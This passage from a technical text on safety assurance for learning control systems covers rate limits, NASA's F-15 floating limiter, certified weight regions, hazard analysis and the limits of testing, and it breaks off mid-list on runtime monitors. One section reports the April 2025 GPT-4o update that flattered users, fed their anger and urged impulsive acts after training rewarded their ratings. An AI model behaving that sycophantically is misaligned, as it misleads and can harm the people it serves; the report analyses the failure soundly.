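A rate limit must be high enough for the system to recover in time and low enough to contain bad learning. Suppose recovery requires a weight change of 0.6, and the time budget leaves 2.9 seconds for learning. The limit must then be at least

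0.6 / 2.9 ≈ 0.21 per second

Now suppose that a monitor takes 0.5 seconds to notice bad learning, and that the aircraft can tolerate a wrong weight change of 0.2. The limit must be at most

0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 per second

Any limit from 0.21 to 0.4 meets both needs. A limit of 0.21 leaves almost no margin, because the weight must move at full speed in the right direction for nearly all of the 2.9 seconds. A limit of 0.3 allows recovery in 2 seconds and keeps the wrong change to 0.15.

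If bad learning goes unnoticed for 1 second, the maximum falls to 0.2 per second, below the minimum, so no rate limit meets both needs. With these numbers, the monitor has to react within 0.97 seconds. If it can't, the engineers have to extend the deadline, promise recovery only from less severe faults, or make the aircraft tolerate a larger error.

The limit could also be low in normal flight and higher after a fault. The software would then have to detect the fault before it could learn quickly, which gives up one advantage of a network that adapts without a fault report.

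When the monitor stops the learning, the wrong change remains in the weight, so the software also has to restore an earlier value. A rate limit does not stop slow drift of the kind Rohrs and colleagues found. A drift of 0.01 per second is far below the limit but moves the weight by 0.6 in a minute, so the software also has to limit the weight's range.

The same calculation works for a model that changes only at each release. If engineers typically notice a problem after three releases, each release may make at most a third of the tolerable change.

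### From a change in weights to a change in behaviour

The calculation assumed that a wrong weight change of 0.2 is tolerable. To justify this assumption, engineers have to know how the change affects the system's behaviour.

In a network that only adds up weighted inputs, engineers can directly calculate how much a change in the weights changes the output. With an input of 10, a change of 0.2 in one weight changes the output by 2. If all seven weights of the F-15's pitch network were wrong by 0.2 in the worst direction, and every input were 10, the output would change by 14, which is more than a pilot's command of 10.

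Networks with many layers can magnify small changes to their weights. If a signal passes through ten layers that each multiply it by a weight of 2, the output is 1,024 times the input. Raising every weight from 2 to 2.1 makes the output 1,668 times the input, an increase of 63%.

When the system chooses between actions, a tiny change can reverse the choice. If a safe action scores 2.00 and a dangerous one 1.99, a change of 0.02 in either score can be enough. A small change can also make a feedback controller unstable. In the system of Rohrs and colleagues, this happens when one weight moves from just above −17 to just below it.

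A bound on sensitivity makes the inference from weights to outputs valid. It is a number K such that, for every permitted set of weights and every permitted input,

change in output ≤ K × change in weights

If the output changes by at most K times the distance the weights move, and K is 10, then the weights may move by up to 0.05 when the output may change by at most 0.5. If the system chooses the action with the highest score, the best safe action must also outscore every dangerous one by more than twice the largest possible change in a score, because the safe action's score may fall while a dangerous one's rises. In a feedback loop, engineers must also prove that the system is stable, because small output changes can build up over time.

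The bound has to hold throughout the permitted region. In one test, *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much a language model's predictions would shift if its weights moved at random within small fixed intervals. The estimate relied on sensitivities at the original weights and ignored interactions between weights. The actual shift was 16 times the estimate when the weights moved an eighth of the permitted distance and 383 times the estimate when they moved the full distance, so an estimate of this kind can't serve as a safety limit.

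### The floating limiter on NASA's F-15

NASA's engineers avoided the problem by limiting the network's output. The learning software ran on a single computer without a backup, as Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. The engineers' main concern was a hardover, a sudden and sustained extreme command that could overload the structure. The pilot also required that switching off the network never change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

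An existing monitor switched off the network when the aircraft exceeded set flight limits, but it acted too late. When the engineers simulated a pitch hardover, the monitor reacted at 6 g, and the aircraft's momentum took the load to about 10.5 g. With a new device, the floating limiter, the load peaked at about 2.3 g.

The floating limiter places a window around each command from the network. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the network likes. The window tries to stay centred on the command but can only drift at a set speed. If the command keeps moving in one direction faster than that, it reaches the edge, and three things happen:

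1. The limiter holds the command at the edge of the window.
2. It signals the network to stop learning.
3. It starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge when the time runs out, the aircraft returns to its conventional controller.

The network also disengages if a command leaves a fixed overall range. Without this limit, a command that grew slowly enough to stay inside the window could grow indefinitely, as Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) explain in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, a design study for the project.

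Larson and colleagues list the settings for a stabilator locked at its normal position:

| Setting | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free movement from the centre of the window (degrees/s²) | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Drift speed before a failure (degrees/s³) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Drift speed in the first 3 seconds after it (degrees/s³) | 150 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Drift speed after that (degrees/s³) | 500 | 90 | 0.01 |
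| Overall range (degrees/s²) | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Time at the edge before disengagement (s) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Suppose the pitch command is zero and the network suddenly outputs the maximum just after the stabilator has locked. The limiter lets through 52 degrees per second squared. Over the next 0.10 seconds, the limiter's edge moves by another 5, and then the network disengages. The aircraft therefore receives a wrong command of at most about 57 degrees per second squared for a tenth of a second.

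The engineers dealt with the conflict over rate limits by setting different drift speeds before and after a failure. The window hardly moves before a failure, since a healthy aircraft needs little correction, and moves much faster in pitch and roll afterward so that the network can compensate. This was possible because the failures were simulated and the flight computers had the start time of each one. They would not automatically have this information for an unexpected failure.

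To test the limiter, the engineers inserted hardovers into simulated manoeuvres at half-second intervals, which gave 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. In one case with a locked stabilator, the peak was 2.5 g with the limiter and 8.5 g without it. The limiter kept the load on the forward fuselage well below 80% of its design limit, the highest level the team accepted. Without it, the load exceeded 150%.

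The limiter also interfered with legitimate learning. In a few simulations of the most severe failures, it switched off the network just after it was engaged or during the manoeuvre, usually because the pitch command had changed too quickly. The pilot had to pull the stick back slowly enough for the drifting window to keep up.

The floating limiter's window applied only to commands, so it did not cap how fast the weights changed, though the engineers could set separate upper and lower limits on the weights. In one simulator test without any failure, four of the yaw network's weights kept growing throughout. They remained small and had little effect, but a limiter applied only to commands would not reveal such drift until it affected the commands.

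Napolitano and colleagues considered monitoring the sum of the network's weights as well as its output. In simulations, each monitor detected a failure that the other missed, but the team left out the weight monitor to keep the system simple enough to validate.

The limiter can also pass a moderate command that is wrong. If the network wrongly adds 40 degrees per second squared in pitch, the command stays inside the window and the overall range, and the window gradually centres on the error. The limiter protects the structure from violent commands, whatever their cause, but it doesn't check whether a correction is right.

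### A capped correction for damaged robots

A recent method for robots uses a fixed cap instead of a moving window. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, keep a trained control policy frozen and add a learned correction to its commands. The size of the correction is at most

largest gain × largest weights × largest input features

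For example, if the maximum values were 0.5, 0.4 and 1, the correction could never exceed 0.2, whatever the fault. The software also clips each joint's correction directly, at 0.15 in the main experiments. The gain shrinks towards zero when performance is normal.

In simulation, a two-legged running robot with weakened motors scored 3,612 points on average with the frozen policy and 7,239 with the correction. But under some of the most severe faults, four-legged and humanoid robots did worse with the correction than without it. The cap limits how much learning can change a command, but even a small wrong change can make a robot fall. Jayasinghe and colleagues give no formal guarantee of stability.

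Another safeguard in the method blocks any correction that, taken over all joints, opposes the frozen policy's command. This makes sense when motors are too weak, but if a fault made every motor twice as strong, the right correction would halve every command, and the safeguard would block it.

### Computing a safe weight set

Output caps don't ensure that the system still does its job after an update. Engineers usually check this by testing the new version, but full retesting may take too long or require data they no longer have. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead calculate in advance a region of weights in which every version meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. The update can then come from any algorithm and any data, as long as the software projects the resulting weights into that region.

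The region is a box around the current weights. To check it, the method calculates the lowest and highest output that any weights in the box can produce for a given example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an example has the inputs 2 and 1, and that the score for the correct answer is

first weight × 2 + second weight × 1

The box allows 0.8 to 1.2 for the first weight and −0.6 to −0.4 for the second. The lowest possible score for the correct answer is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and the highest is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0. If the same calculation puts the score for the wrong answer between 0.3 and 0.9, the correct answer scores higher for every combination of weights in the box. If the interval for the first weight widened to 0.7–1.3, the correct answer's lowest score would fall to 0.8. The two score ranges would then overlap, and the example would no longer be certified.

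In a deeper network, the range of outputs from one layer becomes the range of inputs to the next. The share of examples still certified after the last layer is a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the whole set. An optimisation algorithm then searches for the largest box that still meets the requirement. It widens the intervals, and a penalty makes it narrow them again when the guaranteed accuracy falls too low.

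Interval arithmetic often gives ranges wider than the true ones because it treats quantities as independent even when they are not. If a network subtracts a value between 0 and 1 from itself, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess accumulates from layer to layer. The guarantee remains valid, but the box becomes smaller than it needs to be, and in a deep network the early layers may hardly be able to change.

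### What the certificate guarantees

The calculation covers a sample of examples, and the requirement concerns all the examples the system might meet. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, supplies the missing margin. For N independent examples and a permitted error probability β, engineers subtract

√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

from the guaranteed accuracy. With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If the box guarantees 92% on the sample, it guarantees 88.1% on the whole population with 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 1.2 points. The result requires that the examples come from the same population as those in service and that nobody used them to choose the box, so the engineers should certify the finished box on fresh data.

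A minimum accuracy requirement also constrains only an average. Under a guarantee of 92%, an update can still change which 8% of answers are wrong, and all of the new errors could fall on the most dangerous cases.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on sequences of image tasks, such as learning handwritten digits two at a time, and on text tasks, including detecting hate speech and judging the sentiment of posts in several languages. In the text tasks, they left the language models unchanged and updated only a single layer that classified their output. In the tasks with photographs, they updated only the last part of the network after the first task. The method generally performed about as well as established techniques for limiting forgetting, which offer no guarantee.

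Keeping the weights in the box can make a new task much harder to learn. In one digit experiment, the network reached an average accuracy of only 20% on its second task. When the researchers used sample data from that task to shape the box, and held 82.5% of the weights fixed, accuracy rose to 73%. Without such data, the best result was 39%. The method therefore suits planned updates better than unexpected damage, for which developers can't collect examples in advance.

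Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training, and calculating the box took about 13 of the 43. A flight computer could not calculate a box in the 0.0125 seconds between updates. Engineers could instead calculate it before take-off and leave only the projection to the flight computer.

### A guarantee for policies that choose actions

Average accuracy on a sample is a poor requirement when a single wrong action can be fatal. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the box method to reinforcement learning and replaces the average with a requirement that must hold in every dangerous situation.

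Engineers first supply a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to harm. In Frozen Lake, a simulated grid with holes in the ice, any move that could end in a hole is unsafe. The software lists every square with at least one unsafe move and looks for a box in which every policy picks a safe move on all these squares.

The policy assigns a probability to each move and takes the most probable one. This choice is hard to optimise directly because it jumps from one move to another, so the method uses the total probability of the safe moves instead. If k moves are safe and their total exceeds k / (k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1 / (k + 1). The unsafe moves together have a total below 1 / (k + 1), so the most probable move is safe.

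For two safe moves, the threshold for their combined probability is two-thirds. Suppose a policy assigns the safe moves probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an unsafe move 0.40. The policy chooses a safe move because 0.45 is the highest probability, but the safe moves total only 0.60, which is too low to certify the choice. The test therefore rejects some safe policies, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

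After every learning step, the software projects the weights back into the box, so the guarantee also covers every intermediate version. The guarantee holds only if the number of situations is finite, each situation has at least one safe action, the starting policy already passes the test, and the system always takes its most probable action.

Each policy learned one layout of a four-by-four Frozen Lake, then adapted to a second. The table gives averages over ten runs. Elastic weight consolidation, an established technique, penalises changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them.

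| Method of adaptation | Dangerous squares in the old layout with a safe choice | Safe journeys in the old layout | Success in the new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One policy chose safely on 88% of the dangerous squares but completed only 10% of its journeys safely, so a policy with a high average can still fail seriously. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt remained completely safe in the old layout, but its success rate in the new layout fell to 88%, while the other methods still reached 100%.

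A policy can stay safe after adaptation and still get worse at its original task. In a second game, the policy had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After adaptation with SafeAdapt, it still avoided every poisoned apple in the old layout, but its average score there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same score as after ordinary retraining.

The guarantee covers only the old layout. In the new one, the agent may fall into holes during and after learning. The equivalent for a damaged aircraft would be a proof that the controller still handles a healthy aircraft safely, with no guarantee for the damaged one.

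Even that limit could block the necessary learning. Suppose the response must be within 20% of the command. In the stabilator example, the healthy aircraft delivers (1 + weight) times the command, so the weight must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. After the jam it delivers half as much, so the weight must lie between 0.6 and 1.4. No weight satisfies both requirements, so a box that protects the healthy aircraft would prevent recovery.

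One solution is to give the network an extra input that identifies the current condition. In Frozen Lake, the policy receives an input identifying the layout, but the apple game has no such input. On an aircraft, a fault detector would have to supply it, and the guarantee would depend on the detector being right.

### Language models in a fixed region

*In-Cell Learning* shows why a fixed region of weights is not necessarily safe. Companies often compress language models by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. All values that round to the same level form an interval, or cell. For example, if neighbouring levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a weight stored as 0.2 can move between 0.15 and 0.25 and still round to 0.2.

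Liu and colleagues used a training method meant to keep each weight inside its cell. Each weight equals its stored value plus a correction, and the formula for the correction keeps it smaller than the distance to the nearest edge of the cell. The models learned 83 to 99% of a collection of new facts. Rounding the weights again reproduced the released file exactly in all but two long runs, in each of which one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell.

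The company can therefore always recover the version it tested. But users receive the model with the corrections, which behaves differently, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that tests of the released model remain valid for the corrected one. In one experiment, they forced the result of a failed training run back into the cells. Every weight was within its limits, yet the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.1 million, compared with about 11 to 29 for a working model.

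The cells also fill up. In repeated updates of a model with 1.7 billion weights, each update left about 78 to 85% of the room that the previous one had left. At 80%, about a third of the original room is left after five updates. The developers can restore the room by rounding the weights to new levels, but this creates a new file, and they have to repeat the tests on it.

### When a certificate no longer applies

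Checking that the new weights are inside the safe set shows only that the certified property holds. If the certificate covers accuracy on English posts, an update that stays inside the set may still ruin the model's performance in French.

Rare cases are the most serious gap in the certificate's coverage. If a dangerous situation makes up one in 10,000 inputs, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. An update inside the box could make the model fail every time in that situation, even if the original model handled it correctly, and the certificate would remain formally valid. Nothing makes the learning algorithm preserve behaviour that neither the certificate nor the new data covers.

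The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues lets engineers add a separate set of dangerous cases with its own required accuracy. Each added requirement can only shrink the box of allowed weights, leaving less room for learning. SafeAdapt avoids sampling by listing every situation, but this only works where there are few enough to list. It also depends on the rule that labels unsafe actions, so its guarantee doesn't cover hazards the rule omits. The rule checks only one step ahead, so an action that causes no immediate harm but leads an aircraft towards an unavoidable stall would count as safe.

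Some useful updates will lie outside the box. For these, the developers can keep the old version in service, calculate a new box around the proposed weights, and switch only if the new box passes. They should check each new box against the original requirements and include the original cases, so that small losses do not add up over successive updates.

This takes time that a damaged aircraft does not have. Engineers could prepare a box before take-off for each kind of damage they expect and let the software choose between them in flight, but they would have no box for damage they did not expect.

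## Why failure modes cannot all be listed in advance

The deadlines, rate limits and safe weight sets described so far mostly protect against conditions that engineers identified in advance through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. For a system that learns, engineers can never be sure that this search is complete.

### How engineers find failure modes

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers write down how each component can fail, what the failure does to the whole system and how they will deal with it. One entry for the F-15 would be a jam in the actuator that moves the left stabilator. The aircraft then pitches half as strongly as the pilot commands and also rolls, and the remedy is the learned correction. Daniels and Tudor point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) that such methods work well for mechanical parts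 because engineers know how these parts fail and how often. Software doesn't corrode or suffer fatigue, so this knowledge doesn't apply to it.

Functional failure analysis starts from the functions a system should perform. Engineers ask what would happen if the system failed to perform one or performed it wrongly, and they change the design where the consequences would be serious. In a guide-word study, they apply a fixed set of words, such as "more" or "late", to each signal and look for the causes and consequences of each deviation. Kurd and Kelly note that this can uncover hazards nobody had considered.

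The table applies six guide words to the extra pitch command that the network adds after the jam. As before, the pilot commands 10 and the correct weight is 1.

| Guide word | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | The dead zone is too wide, so the network never starts learning | The aircraft delivers 5 |
| Less | A damping term holds the weight at 0.5 | The aircraft delivers 7.5 |
| More | The surface has come free, but the weight is still 1 | The aircraft delivers 20 |
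| Reverse | The software calculates the error with the wrong sign | Each update weakens the response further |
| Late | The error signal reaches the network after a delay | The aircraft oscillates |
| As well as | The network also reacts to sensor noise | The nose shakes |

People using the guide words still have to think of the failure modes themselves. Slow weight drift would fit under "more", for example, but a team working before Rohrs and colleagues demonstrated it would have had good reason to leave it out, because the existing proofs indicated that such controllers were stable.

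### Unlimited kinds of damage

A stabilator can jam at any angle, and a wing can lose any part of its area. Engineers usually test a few points in such a continuous range and assume that the system behaves similarly in between. This is reasonable for a steel beam, because a beam that can support ten tonnes can also support nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that the assumption is not valid for software, because a small change in input can cause a large change in output. Software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

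Faults can combine. Ten listed faults form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, before engineers consider how severe each fault is or which occurs first. The same symptom can also have different causes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot may have misjudged the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late, and each cause needs a different correction.

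Online learning makes a complete list even less likely because engineers use it mainly where they can't predict the conditions.

### Failures that learning creates

Learning also adds failure modes that a fixed controller doesn't have. As described earlier, a network can forget a correct response, and it can fit sensor noise when control is already good and there is little else to learn from. It can also hide a growing fault until the controls can no longer produce the response the pilot needs.

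Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tail surface loses 1% of its original effectiveness every minute. The controller can command at most 25, and learning keeps up with the loss.

| Time | Response to a command of 10, without learning | Response to a command of 10, with learning | Largest possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 min | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 min | 6 | 10 | 15 |
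| 60 min | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 min | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Without learning, the pilot would probably notice the weaker response within 20 minutes, but with learning the aircraft feels normal for an hour. After the first 20 minutes, the aircraft can no longer perform an emergency manoeuvre that requires a response of 20. For the next 40 minutes, neither the pilot nor a monitor of the tracking error would detect this in ordinary flight.

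The learning works as intended, so a search for software errors would find nothing. But the fault is visible in the weight, which rises from 0 to 0.25 after 20 minutes and to 1.5 after an hour. Engineers could require an alarm when the learned correction uses more than a stated share of the available control. Jacklin suggests monitoring whether the aircraft's condition is beyond the controller's authority. However, engineers will add such an alarm only if they have thought of this failure mode.

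### Repairs that move the failure

Correcting one failure can cause another. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, simulated a car in which a neural network detects pedestrians and a fixed controller applies the brakes. The first version consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. The researchers tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result | Remaining problem |
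|---|---|---|
| A larger network and different detection thresholds | The car missed fewer children | It braked unnecessarily more often, and too late at short distances |
| Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather | Some failures linked to clothing and bad weather remained |
| Retraining on 50 examples of failures | Detection confidence rose by less than 5% | The car still failed with children and in fog |
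| Partial braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% | Two of 25 runs still ended in a collision |

Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that changing the model alone can "shift failure modes rather than eliminate them". With a lower detection threshold, for example, the car brakes for more children but also for more shadows. The researchers attribute the late braking to the larger network, which increased computing time from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. But a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers only about two centimetres in the additional time, so the late braking probably had another cause as well.

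The experiments were small, and the researchers retrained the network between versions, so this was not online learning. The failed attempt with 50 examples is still relevant because a system that learns in service may see few examples of a rare failure. The researchers could compare each version with the last and notice the unnecessary braking. When a system changes its own weights during operation, that comparison happens only if engineers have built it in. Bennaceur and colleagues warn that even with such checks, repeated repair is not guaranteed to reach a version that meets every requirement.

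### Why testing does not close the gap

Engineers cannot practically find the missing failure modes by simulating every combination of the uncertain quantities, such as airspeed, jam angle and sensor delay, because the number of combinations grows as quickly as it does for the network's weights. Three quantities with five values each need 5<sup>3</sup> = 125 runs (Jacklin's paper prints 243, which is 3<sup>5</sup>), and twenty such quantities need about 10<sup>14</sup>. Using far fewer values would leave large regions unexplored, which Jacklin considers unacceptable for certification.

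Random sampling avoids this explosion. If 3,000 randomly chosen flights all succeed, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 such flights would fail, however many quantities vary. But this holds only for the mix of conditions from which they drew the flights, and nobody knows how often each kind of damage will occur in service.

Aviation also demands much lower failure rates. The limit mentioned earlier, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (10<sup>−9</sup> per hour), is not excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system failing at exactly that rate would give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the total risk would be higher.

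The necessary testing time follows from a short formula. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of T hours without one is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, engineers need enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 5%:

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, T is about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours. The safety standard IEC 61508 gives the same figure in a table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need to operate for 1,000 years without a failure to reach that total.

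Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered several ways to quantify this reliability and found none that works. One is to predict reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix errors. They applied this method to six programs and estimated that finding the last error that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Ordinary testing would miss most of these faults.

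All these calculations assume that the software stays the same, but the NASA controller changed its weights 80 times a second. Daniels and Tudor explain that after any change, the count of failure-free hours restarts from zero unless someone can justify keeping the earlier hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much this can reduce the system's reliability.

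Engineers can reasonably treat the software of a learning controller as unchanging if it resets the weights before every flight. The learning rule is fixed, the weights are only stored data, and each flight starts from the same state, so engineers can add up the hours from separate flights. This argument is much weaker if the weights carry over from one flight to the next. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a stored counter that can't go above 65,535. The program works 65,535 times in a row and fails the next time. Similarly, a million one-hour tests that all start with fresh weights can't reveal a drift that takes 100 hours to make the aircraft unstable. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure rate changes during operation, engineers would have to measure it separately for each stage, which takes even more testing.

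Daniels and Tudor reject most statistical estimates of software reliability because those estimates assume the same chance of success on every run. Butler and Finelli accept a failure rate in principle, because the inputs that trigger errors arrive unpredictably. Yet all four conclude that engineers can't demonstrate very low failure rates by testing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests can miss a failure even when developers have time to run them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week at the time. OpenAI trained and tested the new version before release, and its weights did not change while people used it, so this was not continuous learning.

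OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new model was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively.

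| Check before release | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No detailed results published for this update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | General behaviour, without specific instructions to look for sycophancy | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
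| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Sycophancy test | None existed in the release process | None |

OpenAI considered the testers' doubts but released the update because of the positive results from users. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. This reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days from the start of the release, and full recovery about five.

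The failure was foreseeable. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its guidelines discouraged such behaviour. Its researchers were also studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The case shows that developers can know about a failure mode and still not test for it, but it doesn't prove that a complete list is impossible.

The trial with users also shared a weakness with the training, because both relied partly on users' ratings. A model that won approval through flattery could therefore do well in both. The water heater described earlier had the same problem when its learning and its safety checks relied on the same faulty thermometer. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

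OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the measured results look good, but acknowledged that its tests won't catch everything.

More frequent updates would make such a failure harder to deal with. Cursor releases new versions of its coding model as often as every five hours. If a fault went unnoticed for three days, Cursor might already have released about 14 newer versions, some of them trained on sessions with a faulty version.

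### Limiting effects whatever the cause

Failures can have countless causes, but they lead to far fewer kinds of harm. Engineers can therefore specify what must never happen, whatever the cause. For example, Kurd and Kelly's criterion requires that a network not produce hazardous outputs, even when its inputs are wrong.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) sets safety requirements for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers one aircraft into formation with another flown by a person. The network's aircraft must keep a minimum distance, remain under control, stay within its permitted airspace and avoid manoeuvres that could injure the pilot or damage the aircraft. None of these requirements specifies a cause of failure, so they also apply to faults that nobody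 foresaw.

People still have to identify the harm, choose something measurable that indicates it and set a limit. They also have to determine how early the software must act. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the permitted distance but approaching too fast to avoid a violation. At a closing speed v and a maximum deceleration a, the aircraft needs a distance of

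v² / (2a)

to stop closing in. Suppose the closing speed is 20 metres per second and the maximum deceleration is 2 metres per second squared. The aircraft then needs 100 metres. If the minimum separation is 150 metres, the software has to act at a distance of at least 250 metres. If damage halves the deceleration, the aircraft needs 200 metres, and the software has to act at 350 metres. A threshold calculated for the healthy aircraft would come 100 metres too late.

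The minimum separation is therefore the same whatever the cause, but the point at which the software has to act depends on the cause. Engineers can calculate that point for the worst damage they expect, but not for damage they haven't considered. With a language model, the difficulty starts earlier, because a requirement not to encourage harmful impulses is useful only if someone can define and measure such encouragement.

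### Looking for unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works backwards from harm to the commands that could lead to it. Engineers first list the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then diagram everything that issues commands, including people, and the feedback it receives. For each command, they check four ways it could be unsafe, describe scenarios that could make it unsafe, and derive requirements.

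If the command is an update to a weight in the stabilator example, it could be unsafe in these ways:

- **Given in the wrong situation:** the software changes the weight because of a faulty sensor reading, although the aircraft is responding correctly.
- **Not given when necessary:** a dead zone blocks learning although the error matters in the current manoeuvre.
- **Continued for too long or stopped too soon:** the weight keeps growing while the output is at its cap.
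- **Given too early or too late:** the software updates the weight again before the aircraft has responded to the last update.

Only the first of these involves a broken part. The others can occur when every component works as designed, so an analysis of component failures could easily miss them. STPA also covers human decisions and interactions between components, which makes it better suited to learning systems than a list of component failures.

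But the analysis covers only what people put into the diagram and the list of hazards. Hobbs and colleagues drew on regulations, interviews and earlier projects, and took three of their six hazards from earlier studies of piloted and unpiloted aircraft flying together. For GPT-4o, an analyst would have had to include users' ratings as feedback to the training process and realise that flattery could earn a high rating.

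Hobbs and colleagues also excluded many unforeseen conditions by assumption. Flights take place in daylight and good visibility, with almost no other traffic nearby. The human pilots take control and end the test if anything unexpected happens, and the researchers assume that a pilot or the ground crew will notice in time. These precautions are sensible for a flight test, but an unpiloted aircraft in regular service would have no safety pilot on board. Because the test was hypothetical, we can't tell from the study how many failure modes the analysis missed.

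### Searching simulations for failures

Computers can also search for failures without running every combination. Jacklin describes RASCLE, a NASA tool that calculates which change in the uncertain quantities reduces stability fastest. It moves in that direction and repeats the calculation, with the aim of reaching an unstable region in as few runs as possible. With 20 quantities, such a search could estimate the direction from 21 runs, one for the current point and one for a small change in each quantity. A hundred steps would then take 2,100 runs instead of 10<sup>14</sup>.

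This search works when stability declines gradually towards the failure. If the failure comes without warning, as with the counter at 65,535, nearby cases appear normal and give no guidance. The search may also stop at one weak point and miss a worse one elsewhere, so engineers need to repeat it from different starting points.

Bennaceur and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find failures in their braking system. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that combines a type of pedestrian, an environment and a behaviour into a scenario. The software generated scenarios and simulated them. When it created the next set, it favoured those that had led to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking. The researchers then separated realistic failures from those in conditions the car was not meant to handle. They found that the car failed with children, with pedestrians crossing from left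 to right and in bad weather.

The search can't produce anything outside the grammar. If the grammar doesn't include dogs, the search will never test what happens when one runs into the road. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose extending the grammar as people discover new failures. The results also depend on the simulator. If it represents a damaged wing incorrectly, the search may find failures that wouldn't occur in flight and miss some that would.

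Engineers also have to decide what the software should do about a failure that none of these methods found. They can't tailor the response to an unknown cause, so they need a default that is safe in as many situations as possible, such as freezing the weights and handing over to a simpler controller. The software could switch to this default when a harmful effect approaches its limit, or when a novelty detector flags an input unlike those it has processed before.

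## Monitors that stop learning and fallback controllers

The aircraft keeps moving while the system freezes the weights and hands over to a simpler controller. A requirement for this default response therefore has to specify what triggers it, how early it must start, and which controller takes over.

### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty sensor has led the roll network to learn a wrong correction. The pilot holds the stick still, but the aircraft rolls to the right at 20 degrees per second. The safety limit is a bank angle of 60 degrees. A runtime monitor compares the bank angle with a lower alarm limit 80 times a second, and the response has four steps:

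1. The bank angle crosses the alarm limit. The monitor waits for eight readings in a row above the limit, so that a single bad reading can't trigger it.
2. The software freezes the weights. This stops the wrong correction from growing but doesn't remove it.
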